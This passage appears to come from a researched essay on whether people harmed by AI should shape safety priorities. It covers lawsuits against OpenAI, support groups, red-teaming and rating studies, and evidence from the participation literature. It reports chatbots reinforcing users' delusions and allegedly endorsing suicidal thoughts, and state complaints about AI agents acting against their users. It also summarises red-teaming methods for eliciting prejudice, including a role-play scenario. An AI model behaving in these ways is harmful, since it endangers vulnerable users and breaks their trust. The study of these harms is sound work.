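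### Who advised OpenAI on the changes

The families' cases may have increased the pressure on OpenAI, but the company asked experts how to respond. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists six members, all researchers or doctors, who advise the company while it makes the decisions. Before launching parental controls, OpenAI had asked some of them which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a child might be in distress. Bereaved parents might have had useful views on these questions of priority.

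By October 2025 more than 170 clinicians had also helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers, rating responses or commenting on its approach. Clinicians were a sensible choice. A parent can describe what a chatbot wrote to her son and what she would have wanted to know, but that experience does not qualify her to decide how it should answer someone with psychosis.

OpenAI moved a little closer to involving affected people in August 2026. It wrote in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) that its work with young people should draw on "lived experience" rather than assumptions. It promised to convene teenagers, families, clinicians and school psychologists. Youth representatives had attended a meeting earlier that year. None of this reserves a place for people harmed by a chatbot, and families suing OpenAI may find it hard to advise the company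 at the same time.

### Other developers and support groups

Character.AI made a more drastic change than OpenAI. After lawsuits by Garcia and other parents, it announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with several families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths. Character.AI makes companion chatbots and is not usually counted among the frontier developers, but its decision shows that a company can withdraw a feature from all minors when children's deaths threaten its business.

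People have also reported crises after using other chatbots from frontier developers. The Pulitzer Center reports that a man named Jim had never experienced psychosis or mania before he began talking to xAI's Grok. He later came across a news story about the Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson founded in Canada after a relative's delusional episode with ChatGPT led to a court-ordered hospital stay.

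The group had about 200 members by January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Some had been through a delusional episode, and others were friends or relatives of someone who had. The group also puts people in touch with lawyers and mental health professionals, The National reported in *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). Brooks became the group's first employee and is one of the people suing OpenAI.

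Developers could learn from the group because its members can compare many cases. In The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, Brooks describes three kinds of delusion he sees in the group. Some concern mathematics and logic, and others are spiritual, which he finds harder to disprove. In the third kind, the chatbot sides with the user in a personal conflict and feeds a sense of persecution. Developers could write a test for each kind. But OpenAI names no organisation of harmed users as an adviser in its posts about this work between August 2025 and August 2026. The group also has little money. Brisson was funding it from his earlier businesses and expected to be able to continue for about another year and a half.

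### The lawsuits by December 2026

In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. That month, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement until the facts had come out in court. It also announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and planned to let adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user seemed to need support.

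By December there were 33 coordinated cases, and the judge, Ethan Schulman, had to consider whether product liability law applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that it does not, because ChatGPT is a service. The families argue that ChatGPT is a product with a defective design. If they win on this point, they will not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they will still have to show that a defect caused the harm.

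Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father interviewed in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), is one of the newer plaintiffs. His 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its improved safeguards. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the family alleges that Mathias told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If this is true, the new safeguards failed in his case, though a single death cannot show whether such failures have become rarer. The dispute may also be partly about policy, because OpenAI had written in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

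Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. In November, Oregon filed a $2 billion lawsuit, alleging that weak age checks and parental controls contributed to a school shooting in British Columbia (EconoTimes, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit*).

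Some of the October complaints cover the main concerns of frontier AI safety as well as harm to children. The states cite AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and Iowa has made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate claim. The states also accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. State lawyers chose these claims, and Bernard and Hendrix do not credit harmed families with suggesting them. Still, lawsuits that draw heavily on harm to users could force OpenAI to defend how it tests its most capable systems.

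### How lawsuits compare with invitations

Measured from when the families sued, changes came sooner after the lawsuits than after Anthropic's public constitution. OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after the Raines sued and announced its new tests after two. Anthropic took about five months to go from publishing its public constitution to using one of the principles in Claude 3. But the lawsuits lose that lead if the time is measured from the deaths. Adam Raine died more than five months before the parental controls launched, and Garcia's son died in February 2024, some 21 months before Character.AI's restrictions for minors took effect.

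Lawsuits have preceded changes that affect far more people than one principle about disability, including parental controls, age estimation and new tests for every major model. But these changes have mostly concerned mental health and child safety. OpenAI put the new tests among its checks for disallowed content, not in the Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles catastrophic risks. The Singapore agenda also covers this subject, but there is no evidence that any particular family put it there.

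When developers consult harmed people, they decide whom to invite and what to ask, and they can ignore the answers. In a lawsuit, the harmed person and her lawyers decide what to accuse the developer of, but she has little control over the remedy unless a court orders it or the developer agrees to it in a settlement. The Raines, who sued OpenAI, asked for parental controls and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI introduced parental controls without waiting for a ruling but did not offer the audits, which would have given an outsider the power to check its work.

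Most of the harmed people discussed so far cannot put this kind of pressure on a frontier developer. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, and the software that Los Angeles police used did not come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A person wrongly flagged by such a system may be able to sue the city, but has no legal claim against an uninvolved company. Data workers can sometimes sue the company that commissioned their work, as the Kenyan moderators have sued Meta, but their claims are mainly about employment.

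That may change as governments use frontier models to summarise case files or assess applications. A claimant could then lose her benefits because a frontier developer's model wrote a bad summary. To trace the harm to the developer, she would have to find out that the agency had used a model, learn which one, and show that the model caused the decision, rather than the caseworker who relied on it. Unlike the Raines, who could start with their son's conversations, she might never see what the model wrote about her.

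## How often do affected people find risks that experts miss?

Nobody seems to have measured how often people harmed by AI find risks that experts miss. Researchers have studied similar groups, including people targeted by a stereotype, chatbot users, hospital patients, and residents consulted about pollution or land use. These people often report something missing from the official list. It is harder to say how much they add, or whether a few more experts would have added as much.

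The answer also depends on whether one counts new risks found, changes in priorities or reductions in harm. Suppose a benefit claimant reports that a chatbot leaves out documents in Polish when it summarises her case. If no expert had listed that failure, she has found a new risk. If the agency then assigns two engineers to the problem, its priorities have changed. Harm falls only if the repair works and fewer claimants lose money. Most AI studies measure the first outcome or something close to it, a few describe the second, and hardly any measure the third. Single successes, such as the Amsterdam council's correct forecast of discrimination, can't show how often any of these outcomes occurs.

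### Counting what a second list adds

In an invented example, a city plans to use a chatbot to summarise benefit claims. Experts list 40 risks. Working separately, people harmed by earlier systems list 25, including 10 that the experts also found. The other 15 bring the combined list to 55 risks, 37.5 per cent more than the experts found alone.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then see what share of a second catch is marked. Here the experts' list is the first catch and the harmed people's list is the second. The experts had already named 10 of the harmed people's 25 risks, or 40 per cent. If they had also found 40 per cent of all the risks, the total would be 100 (40 ÷ 0.4). The two lists together name 55 risks, so both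 groups would have missed 45.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that the harmed people are just as likely to name a risk whether or not the experts named it. This is doubtful, because some risks are obvious to everyone. Suppose 8 of the 10 shared risks are obvious ones, such as the chatbot inventing facts. Without them, the experts have 32 risks, the harmed people have 17, and 2 are shared. The estimate for the less obvious risks is 32 × 17 ÷ 2 = 272, and adding back the 8 obvious ones raises the total from 100 to 280.

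The formula can also overestimate the total. Engineers mostly see the software, and claimants mostly see the letters and the caseworkers, so their lists may overlap little even if together they have found every risk. The true total would then be 55, but the formula would still give 100.

A second list from almost anyone will add something, so the city also needs to know what other people would have added with the same time and pay. It should check which of the new risks are real, too. The results might look like this:

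| Who writes the second list (invented figures) | Risks listed | Missing from the experts' list | Confirmed by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmed people | 25 | 15 | 9 |
| Ten claimants whom no system has harmed | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| Ten more experts | 25 | 8 | 6 |

In this case, the harmed people found nine real risks that the first experts had missed, but only three more than a second panel of experts would have found. The published AI studies each use parts of this design, but they usually lack a second expert panel.

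### Red teaming by people a stereotype targets

Red teaming comes close to a direct test, because participants have to make a system fail, not just predict how it might. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom employers and others often treat as inferior. Each had 45 minutes to make a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express prejudice against people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

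Some participants drew on their own experience. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in his area wanted tutors from prestigious universities. He told the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then disparages the tutor to a friend. Someone who had never looked for tutoring work might not have thought of that scene.

But the researchers also gave everyone templates for attacks, and no outsiders attempted the same task, so the success rate does not show what lived experience contributed. Kim and colleagues found that participants who were more sensitive to bias had more successes. This is partly to be expected, because participants judged their own attempts and someone who notices more prejudice will also count more successes.

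Google DeepMind had already run a larger study with a control group. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected 8,360 conversations in which 225 people tried to make a language model break its rules. Some had to try to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race or gender. Members of the targeted group made half of these attacks, and outsiders made the rest. Other people then rated the conversations, and the researchers compared raters from the targeted group with outsiders.

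| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Conversations rated as breaking the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% |
| Conversations rated as breaking the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% |

Members of a group were no better than outsiders at making the model fail in the assigned way. Their lead on breaking any rule could easily be chance. They did flag more hate speech when they rated conversations, and this is the only clear difference in the table. (The paper's text puts the outsiders' rate for both rules together at 30 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with 41 per cent for each. Its own breakdown gives 39.)

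Among the raters, members objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model didn't challenge a user's bigoted remark. A developer would need both kinds of rater to catch all of these problems.

This work can hurt the people who do it. Distress rose sharply during the Korean sessions, and five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Kim and colleagues had already excluded seven applicants because a screening test suggested a risk of renewed trauma. That was the right decision, but it means a responsible study may have to turn away the people a system has hurt most. Developers have rarely had to face this problem because, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), affected communities are often absent from red teaming or present only as tokens.

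### How much safety ratings differ between groups

Far more people have rated AI outputs than have tried to break AI systems. For *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans judged whether 6,822 short texts in the style of social media posts were toxic to one of eight groups, such as Muslims, women or Asian people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each text, and the two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the texts.

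For posts about women and about Jewish, black and LGBTQ+ people, outsiders more often saw harm where members of the group saw none than missed harm that members saw. The reverse was true for posts about Asian people, and the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common for the other three groups. Members of a group might therefore help experts as much by removing false alarms from a list of risks as by adding to it. This assumes, as Suvarna and colleagues do, that members are right when they disagree with outsiders.

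The figure of 27.5 per cent also exaggerates the difference between the groups, because small panels disagree by chance. If each of six raters has an 80 per cent chance of calling a post toxic, a majority of any three will do so about 90 per cent of the time. Two panels of three will therefore reach different verdicts on about 19 per cent of such posts. The study found statistically significant differences between members and outsiders, but their size can't be measured without knowing how often two panels from the same group disagree.

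Existing detection tools, including OpenAI's, agreed with the members' verdicts on an average of 63.6 per cent of posts. That is a poor result, since a tool that never flagged anything would have agreed on about 60 per cent, the share of posts that were not toxic. Suvarna and colleagues trained a model on the members' ratings, and it beat the best existing tool by 5.5 per cent. Its score measures agreement with the members, so it doesn't show whether the model reduced harm.

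*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) found smaller differences when 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. A black rater would give a higher harm score than a white rater 57 per cent of the time, and a woman a higher score than a man 55 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The figure was 50.3 per cent between the youngest and oldest raters. All these gaps narrowed when people estimated how harmful others would find the image.

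*Just a strange pic* (2025) points out that safety evaluations usually do not separate harm to the rater from harm to others, and that the gap between the two varies by group. A high harm score may therefore mean that an image hurt the rater, or only that she thought it would hurt someone else.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared their diverse raters with people trained to apply a safety policy, who often failed to flag images that the diverse raters found biased. But when choosing the images, the researchers gave priority to those on which the trained raters were split or had mostly disagreed with the person who submitted the image as unsafe. The comparison therefore shows that trained raters miss things, but not how often they do so on ordinary images.

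*DICES Dataset* (2023) collected about 70 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations and about 120 for each of another 350. With so many ratings per conversation, researchers can study how raters disagree instead of just averaging the ratings.

Experts can also disagree with each other about what is safe. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. They disagreed consistently, with a large gap between the strictest and the most lenient. Whether an affected person has found a risk that experts missed could therefore depend on which experts the developer hired.

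All of these raters judged material that someone else gave them. Their answers are evidence of how serious a harm is, which is useful for ranking risks, but the raters could recognise a harmful image without having to discover that the system would produce it.

### Lists from practitioners, chatbot users and AI agents

If AI systems could predict what affected people would say, developers might consult the systems instead of the people. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tried a version of this for companion chatbots. A language model played a series of roles, or agents, such as a parent, a pharmacist or a regulator. Each agent suggested other people with a stake in the chatbot, and the model played them as agents too. The program linked the agents in a network, passed their ideas along it, and could favour risks raised by agents who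 connected otherwise separate parts of the network.

Zhou and colleagues compared the agents with AI practitioners, not with people a chatbot had harmed. In eight workshops from an earlier study, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), 45 practitioners had listed 244 risks, starting from a blank page. The agents and the simpler AI methods tested alongside them matched 108 of these, or 44 per cent, and missed the other 136.

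The network scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty on a five-point scale than a single model did. This doesn't show that agents discover new risks, because the evaluation used only the 108 matched risks, which the practitioners had already named. The agents may have produced good ideas that nobody in the workshops had thought of, but the evaluation would have excluded them. One of the highest scores went to a risk from the "parent" agent, that a user might rely on the chatbot so heavily that they don't build real friendships. The researchers acknowledge that earlier writers had described this risk.

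In a second experiment, 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Five teams started from the practitioners' list of risks and six from the agents' list. All the teams then wrote down the consequences of those risks, and the consequences of those consequences.

| Average number of risks per team | Started from practitioners' list | Started from agents' list |
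|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second step | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third step | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The agents' list seems to have helped people think further ahead, but there were only 11 teams, and the researchers counted the risks without testing whether they were real. About a third of the participants said that technology had harmed them, for instance through misinformation or a loss of privacy. Zhou and colleagues did not report how many of the teams' risks were missing from the practitioners' 244, which would have been a direct measure of what the teams added.

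They also warn against using the agents as substitutes for people. A language model may produce a caricature of a marginalised group, and they say companies must not submit its output to auditors or regulators as evidence of what real stakeholders think.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 960 Americans, who each considered one of 24 situations, such as asking a chatbot for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. The survey asked about half of them what might go wrong. The most common answers were poor-quality output (27.8 per cent) and invented information (26.7 per cent). Few mentioned deliberate misuse or the improper collection of training data, although both are common in published incident reports.

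Li and colleagues sorted the answers using an existing list of failures that researchers had compiled from incidents. They had to add four kinds of failure: over-reliance, poor output, parroting and badly written prompts. They also added a category of harm for being punished by a school or employer for using AI without permission. In that sense, the public found gaps in an expert list. Some experts already knew of at least one of these gaps, since over-reliance was one of the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues' panel had rated.

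The survey is less useful for learning what people overlook, because participants described only one failure each and typically finished in about seven minutes. Someone who wrote about invented facts may also have known about data collection. Most participants used AI themselves, but *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found in incident reports that the people harmed are often not users. The subject of a deepfake, for example, may never have used the program that made it, and a survey of satisfied users will probably not reach her.

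*Anticipating Impacts* (2023) suggests that asking a wider range of people to write scenarios can produce more detailed descriptions of risks than relying only on experts. That is plausible, and the Korean tutor's scene has this kind of detail, but a scenario can describe a known risk in more detail without identifying a new one.

### Audits by ordinary users

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) had 17 people without technical training look for faults in a popular tool that scores online comments for toxicity. Each person labelled a small number of comments. Software then predicted how that person would label the rest and showed where the tool's scores differed most from those predictions, so nobody had to read thousands of comments.

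The participants found faults that formal audits had already identified, and raised what Lam and colleagues call "previously underreported issues". The tool flagged too little veiled hate, and it flagged slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, went further in its summary, writing that some of the problems "hadn't been flagged before". "Underreported" is safer, because somebody may have reported a problem that few people heard about.

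The best-known discovery by users began without researchers in September 2020, when people on Twitter noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over black ones and posted test images to show it. Twitter replied that its tests before launch had found no such bias, but it investigated again. In early May 2021 it began showing standard photographs uncropped, and about two weeks later it reported a 4 per cent departure from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8 per cent departure in favour of women.

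This case is close to ideal as evidence because it includes a fault that the company's experts had missed, a later test that confirmed it, and a change to the product. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that users are well placed to detect such faults because they encounter the system in real situations. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) adds that some user-driven audits have led large companies to change or abandon an algorithm. Neither claim gives a success rate, since unsuccessful complaints rarely become case studies.

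Newer tools should make such audits easier to organise. *WeAudit* (2025) had 45 users examine the image generator Stable Diffusion over three weeks, aiming to produce reports that developers could use. *MonitrLLM* (2026) lets a community record what its members wanted from a language model and whether they got it. A developer could use either tool to run parallel audits by harmed people, ordinary users and professional auditors, and compare their reports.

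Companies may have little interest in asking affected people about risks. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents on responsible AI and found that anticipating risks was one of five main benefits their publishers expected from involving outsiders. Their survey of 130 people who develop AI commercially found that companies involve outsiders mainly for business reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with rules. People harmed by a product they didn't buy may therefore have no chance to change a company's priorities this way.

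### Hospital patients and safety

Medicine has better evidence because researchers can compare what patients say with hospital records. Weissman, Schneider and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Patient-Reported Hospital Adverse Events with Medical Record Review*, interviewed 998 recent hospital patients in Massachusetts and examined their records. Doctors used similar standards to judge whether each source showed an adverse event, meaning an injury caused by medical care, so a patient's complaint did not automatically count as one.

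The interviews revealed at least one adverse event for 23 per cent of patients, and the records did so for 11 per cent. The records contained 11 events that were both serious and preventable, and the interviews added 21 more. Nine of those 21 became known only after the patient had gone home, so the hospital could hardly have recorded them. Even counting only the other 12, which happened during the stay, the interviews more than doubled the number found in the records.

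The patients also missed adverse events that were in their records. Agreement between the two sources was poor, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Together with the two percentages, this implies that roughly half of the patients with an adverse event in their records described none in the interview. Many patients were interviewed months after leaving hospital, and those who had died or were too ill to talk could not be interviewed.

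Of all the studies, this one comes closest to measuring what harmed people know, and it strongly supports asking them. But it counted cases rather than kinds of risk. A hospital that learns of an unrecorded infection after surgery finds out that infections are more common than it thought, but every surgeon already knows that they happen. For AI, the closest parallel would be to interview people whose benefit claims an algorithm had flagged and compare their accounts with the agency's files.

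Knowing about more problems does not necessarily make people safer. In the PRASE trial, Lawton, O'Hara and colleagues (2017) tested whether patients' reports could improve safety on 33 wards in five English hospitals. They randomly assigned wards either to carry on as usual or to collect patients' views with a 44-question survey and an incident reporting form. Staff on the wards that collected patients' views received a summary and were supposed to meet, agree on a plan and carry it out.

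About 86 per cent of the patients approached took part, but neither main measure of safety had clearly improved after six or twelve months. One measure covered common harms such as falls and pressure sores, and the other used the patients' own answers. Many wards did little to carry out their plans. The wards that followed the programme most closely improved the most. This may mean that the programme works when staff act on it, or that well-run wards were better at both following it and improving safety. With only 33 wards, the trial could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

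Patients may want different research as well. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) compared the priorities that patients and clinicians had agreed in 14 James Lind partnerships with registered trials. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18 per cent of the treatments in the priorities, 37 per cent of those in non-commercial trials and 86 per cent of those in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians more often wanted to know about topics such as physical therapy, psychological treatment and how services work.

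The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it suggests that researchers working without patients' input had neglected questions that mattered to patients. Part of the gap exists because companies pay for trials of products they can sell and regulators require trials of new drugs. Clinicians also helped set the priorities, so the figures do not separate patients' preferences from clinicians'. Crowe and colleagues measured how priorities differed but did not measure whether they changed.

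### Public participation in environmental decisions

Environmental agencies have consulted residents for decades on matters such as where to put a waste site or how to manage a river. In *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), a US National Research Council panel reviewed the research and concluded that participation, when done well, improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions. The panel also warned that a badly run process can reduce both.

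That conclusion depends heavily on the phrase "when done well." If people call a process good because it ended well, the claim is true by definition. The panel partly avoided this problem by naming conditions that an agency can check in advance, such as enough money and staff, a clear purpose, and a commitment to use the results. It also recommended that scientific analysis and public discussion inform each other throughout, which is roughly what the farmers and local scientists in Cumbria eventually did.

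Much of the evidence comes from case surveys. Researchers score published accounts of individual decisions on a fixed set of questions, such as how much new information the participants supplied, then look for patterns across the cases. Thomas Beierle (2002) surveyed 239 American cases in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*. In most of the cases with relevant evidence, participants had added information, ideas or analysis, and the decision was better than it would otherwise have been.

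*Does Stakeholder Participation Improve Environmental Governance?* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2023) covers a larger set of cases, 305 from 22 Western democracies. Several people coded each case separately, so the scores depend less on one reader's opinion. The more power participants had over a decision, the higher the environmental standards it tended to set.

Careful coding cannot correct for a one-sided set of cases. Academics are more likely to write about a process that produced something interesting, and some of them helped to run it. An author who never mentions new information may have seen none or not thought it worth recording. Agencies also choose when to invite the public, and may do so mainly when a dispute looks solvable. Few of the cases can be closely compared with a decision that officials made alone, so "better than what would otherwise have happened" is often the writer's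 own judgement.

The participants also differ from harmed people because many represented organisations, including businesses and environmental groups with their own scientists. A stricter standard reflects a changed priority, but it may not lead to cleaner water. Newig's result doesn't show that the participants knew something officials had missed, because an environmental group with power over a decision could obtain a stricter standard simply by wanting one and pushing for it.

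## Does involving harmed people mainly confer legitimacy?

Even if harmed people rarely find a risk that experts missed, they might still deserve a say in AI safety priorities. But critics suspect that institutions invite them because their presence makes a decision look fair.

"Legitimacy" can mean three things here. Suppose a government institute asks six people whom welfare algorithms wrongly accused of fraud to comment on next year's tests of frontier models. First, the six may have a right to be asked, whatever they go on to say. Second, newspaper readers who hear about the meeting may trust the choice of tests more, which is perceived legitimacy. Third, if the institute had already signed the contracts for those tests, its legitimacy is borrowed, because readers trust the choice in the mistaken belief that the six people influenced it.

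### Who has a right to be heard?

The usual basis for a right to participate is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic democratic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control.

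This argument holds even if participants tell experts nothing new. A court hears the defendant even when the judge has read all the evidence, and few people would abolish the hearing if researchers showed that defendants seldom say anything new. By the same reasoning, a city should hear from claimants before it scores them for fraud risk, even if a consultant could have listed every risk they mention.

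The principle also covers people whom elections exclude. In their introduction to a volume of essays on it, Archon Fung and Sean Gray describe people whose interests a state profoundly affects but who have no democratic way to protect those interests, because the state's democracy doesn't extend beyond its borders. A data worker in Nairobi, for example, cannot vote for the American officials who regulate OpenAI.

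It is difficult to decide who counts as affected. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that the answer is circular, because a decision's effects depend on the options considered, and those depend on who is deciding. Suppose the institute has to choose between a test for cyberattacks and a test for bioweapons. Benefit claimants seem to have no special stake in that choice. But if claimants had helped to draw up the options, these might have included a test of whether models leave out evidence when they summarise benefit cases, and claimants would then have had a large stake in the choice. Goodin concluded that a consistent version of the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means almost everybody. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique,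 accepts this as the only coherent reading but argues that it defeats the principle's original purpose, which was to settle who should take part in the decision.

The objection is hard to avoid with frontier AI. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT alone, and a pandemic engineered with AI would threaten even people who have never used a computer. If everybody is affected, having been harmed by an earlier system does not entitle anyone to a role in setting safety priorities.

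One response is to give people with more at stake a larger say. According to the same critique, if the right to take part rests on people's interests, it is far from obvious that everyone should have an equal share. This would give harmed people a larger say in some decisions but not others. When officials decide how carefully to test a model that summarises benefit claims, someone who lives on benefits has far more at stake than a salaried engineer, but both have their lives at stake in a pandemic.

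Past harm is also only a rough guide to who is at risk next. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false face recognition match, may be no more likely than his neighbours to be misidentified again. Unlike them, he has a claim against the police for an explanation and a remedy, but that doesn't entitle him to help choose future research. The all-affected principle therefore gives harmed people a good case for being heard on systems like those that hurt them, but a much weaker case for votes on the whole frontier safety agenda.

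### How much participation raises acceptance

Researchers can test whether people accept a decision more readily when citizens took part in it. Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, analysed 12 experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 participants. In one experiment, Dutch adults watched a short cartoon film about a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in their municipality. In one version, 40 residents chosen by lot discussed the plan, and the municipality did what most of them preferred. In the other, the mayor and aldermen decided among themselves.

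The Swedish experiments compared forms of direct voting, such as a referendum on banning religious symbols in schools, with decisions by politicians or officials. Two were field experiments in which school classes received about $290 on average and had to either donate it to Doctors Without Borders or keep it for a party.

Participants then rated the fairness of the process. Werner and Marien found higher ratings for the participatory process in all 12 experiments, although in one of them the difference could just about be chance. The appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?* gives the results of each experiment on a scale from 0 (least fair) to 1 (most fair), so it is possible to compare the effect of participation with that of getting the result one wanted:

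| Rise in perceived fairness | Smallest | Simple average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens took part | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| The decision went the participant's way | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

On the seven-point scale participants used, the averages come to about 1.0 and 1.2 points. Getting the preferred result had a larger effect than participation in eight experiments, a smaller effect in three, and an equal effect in one. Participation also raised ratings among people who disliked the result. In the largest experiment, with 1,001 Swedish adults, a referendum raised losers' ratings by 0.20 and winners' ratings by only about 0.06.

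People can think a process is fair and still not accept its result. In a larger set of similar experiments, Swedish researchers also asked people how willing they were to accept the decision. Getting the outcome they preferred mattered about twice as much as how the decision was made. Among the 1,001 Swedish adults, holding a referendum made no clear difference to acceptance. A panel of harmed people might therefore convince the public that an institute chose its tests fairly, without getting anyone to accept tests they think are a waste of money.

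### What happens when officials ignore the advice

In the Dutch films, the municipality always did what the residents wanted. Most advisory bodies have no such guarantee, so an experiment that 3,102 people in Flanders completed in 2020 is a better test for them. Participants read fictional newspaper articles about how the regional government would spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 citizens chosen by lot had recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a citizens' panel.

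Political support tended to be higher with a panel than without one if the government adopted both recommendations, but lower if it adopted neither. (The participants were older, better educated and more often male than the Flemish population.) In an earlier experiment with a similar result, one player divided $20, keeping $17 and leaving $3 for the other. People who had been allowed to speak before the decision thought the divider less fair than people who had not.

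Consulting people and then ignoring them can thus do an institution more harm than never asking. But the researchers in Flanders told every participant what the government had done with the advice. Outside an experiment, a company can announce that it has consulted harmed people and never mention what they recommended. The public has no reason to withdraw its support if it doesn't know that the company rejected any recommendations.

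Public participation may make an institution's decision-making seem more legitimate mainly to people who distrust it. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, asked 2,083 South Korean adults about plans to build a park and to merge local schools. Adding a citizens' forum made the process seem more legitimate to people whether or not they liked the decision. The effect was strong among those who distrusted elites and minimal among those who did not. Many people harmed by public algorithms have good reason to distrust officials, so a forum might win over the critics an agency finds hardest to persuade. This is a benefit if the forum has influence, but it also gives the agency a good reason to hold a forum that has none.

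Harmed people who are always outvoted on a panel may also come to see it as less legitimate. *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* reports a January 2019 experiment that randomly assigned 2,146 people in Ireland to win or lose in three referendums. Each further loss made people less willing to accept the decision and less likely to think the process legitimate. After three losses, they thought less of the political system as a whole. Two claimants on a committee of 15 could easily lose three votes within a year.

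None of these experiments concerned AI, and participants were judging governments, which voters can remove, unlike companies. It is also unclear whether harmed people would add anything that randomly chosen citizens would not. In Luxembourg in 2022, researchers told people about the make-up of a citizens' assembly on climate policy, and this had no general effect on their reactions. To test this for AI, researchers could tell one group that a developer's staff had chosen its safety tests alone, a second that a randomly chosen panel had helped, and a third that people harmed by AI had helped. They would also need to vary whether the developer took the advice.

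### The charge of participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers that their growing enthusiasm for participation could lead them to repeat the failures of older fields. Development agencies have used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Some cities won't approve a building project until the developer has held public workshops, but planners can run these workshops and ignore what residents say.

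Sloane and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people supply the labour or data that an AI system needs, for instance by labelling images or solving CAPTCHAs. Participation as consultation is a short exercise in which the organiser asks for views when it chooses. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership with the people a system may harm, and includes ways for them to obtain redress.

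The first category is broad enough to cover both anybody whose clicks improve a map and the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Sloane and colleagues want developers to acknowledge all of this as participation so that they also acknowledge what they owe in return. This helps in arguments about consent and pay, but it helps less in judging an advisory panel, where the question is whether the members could have changed anything.

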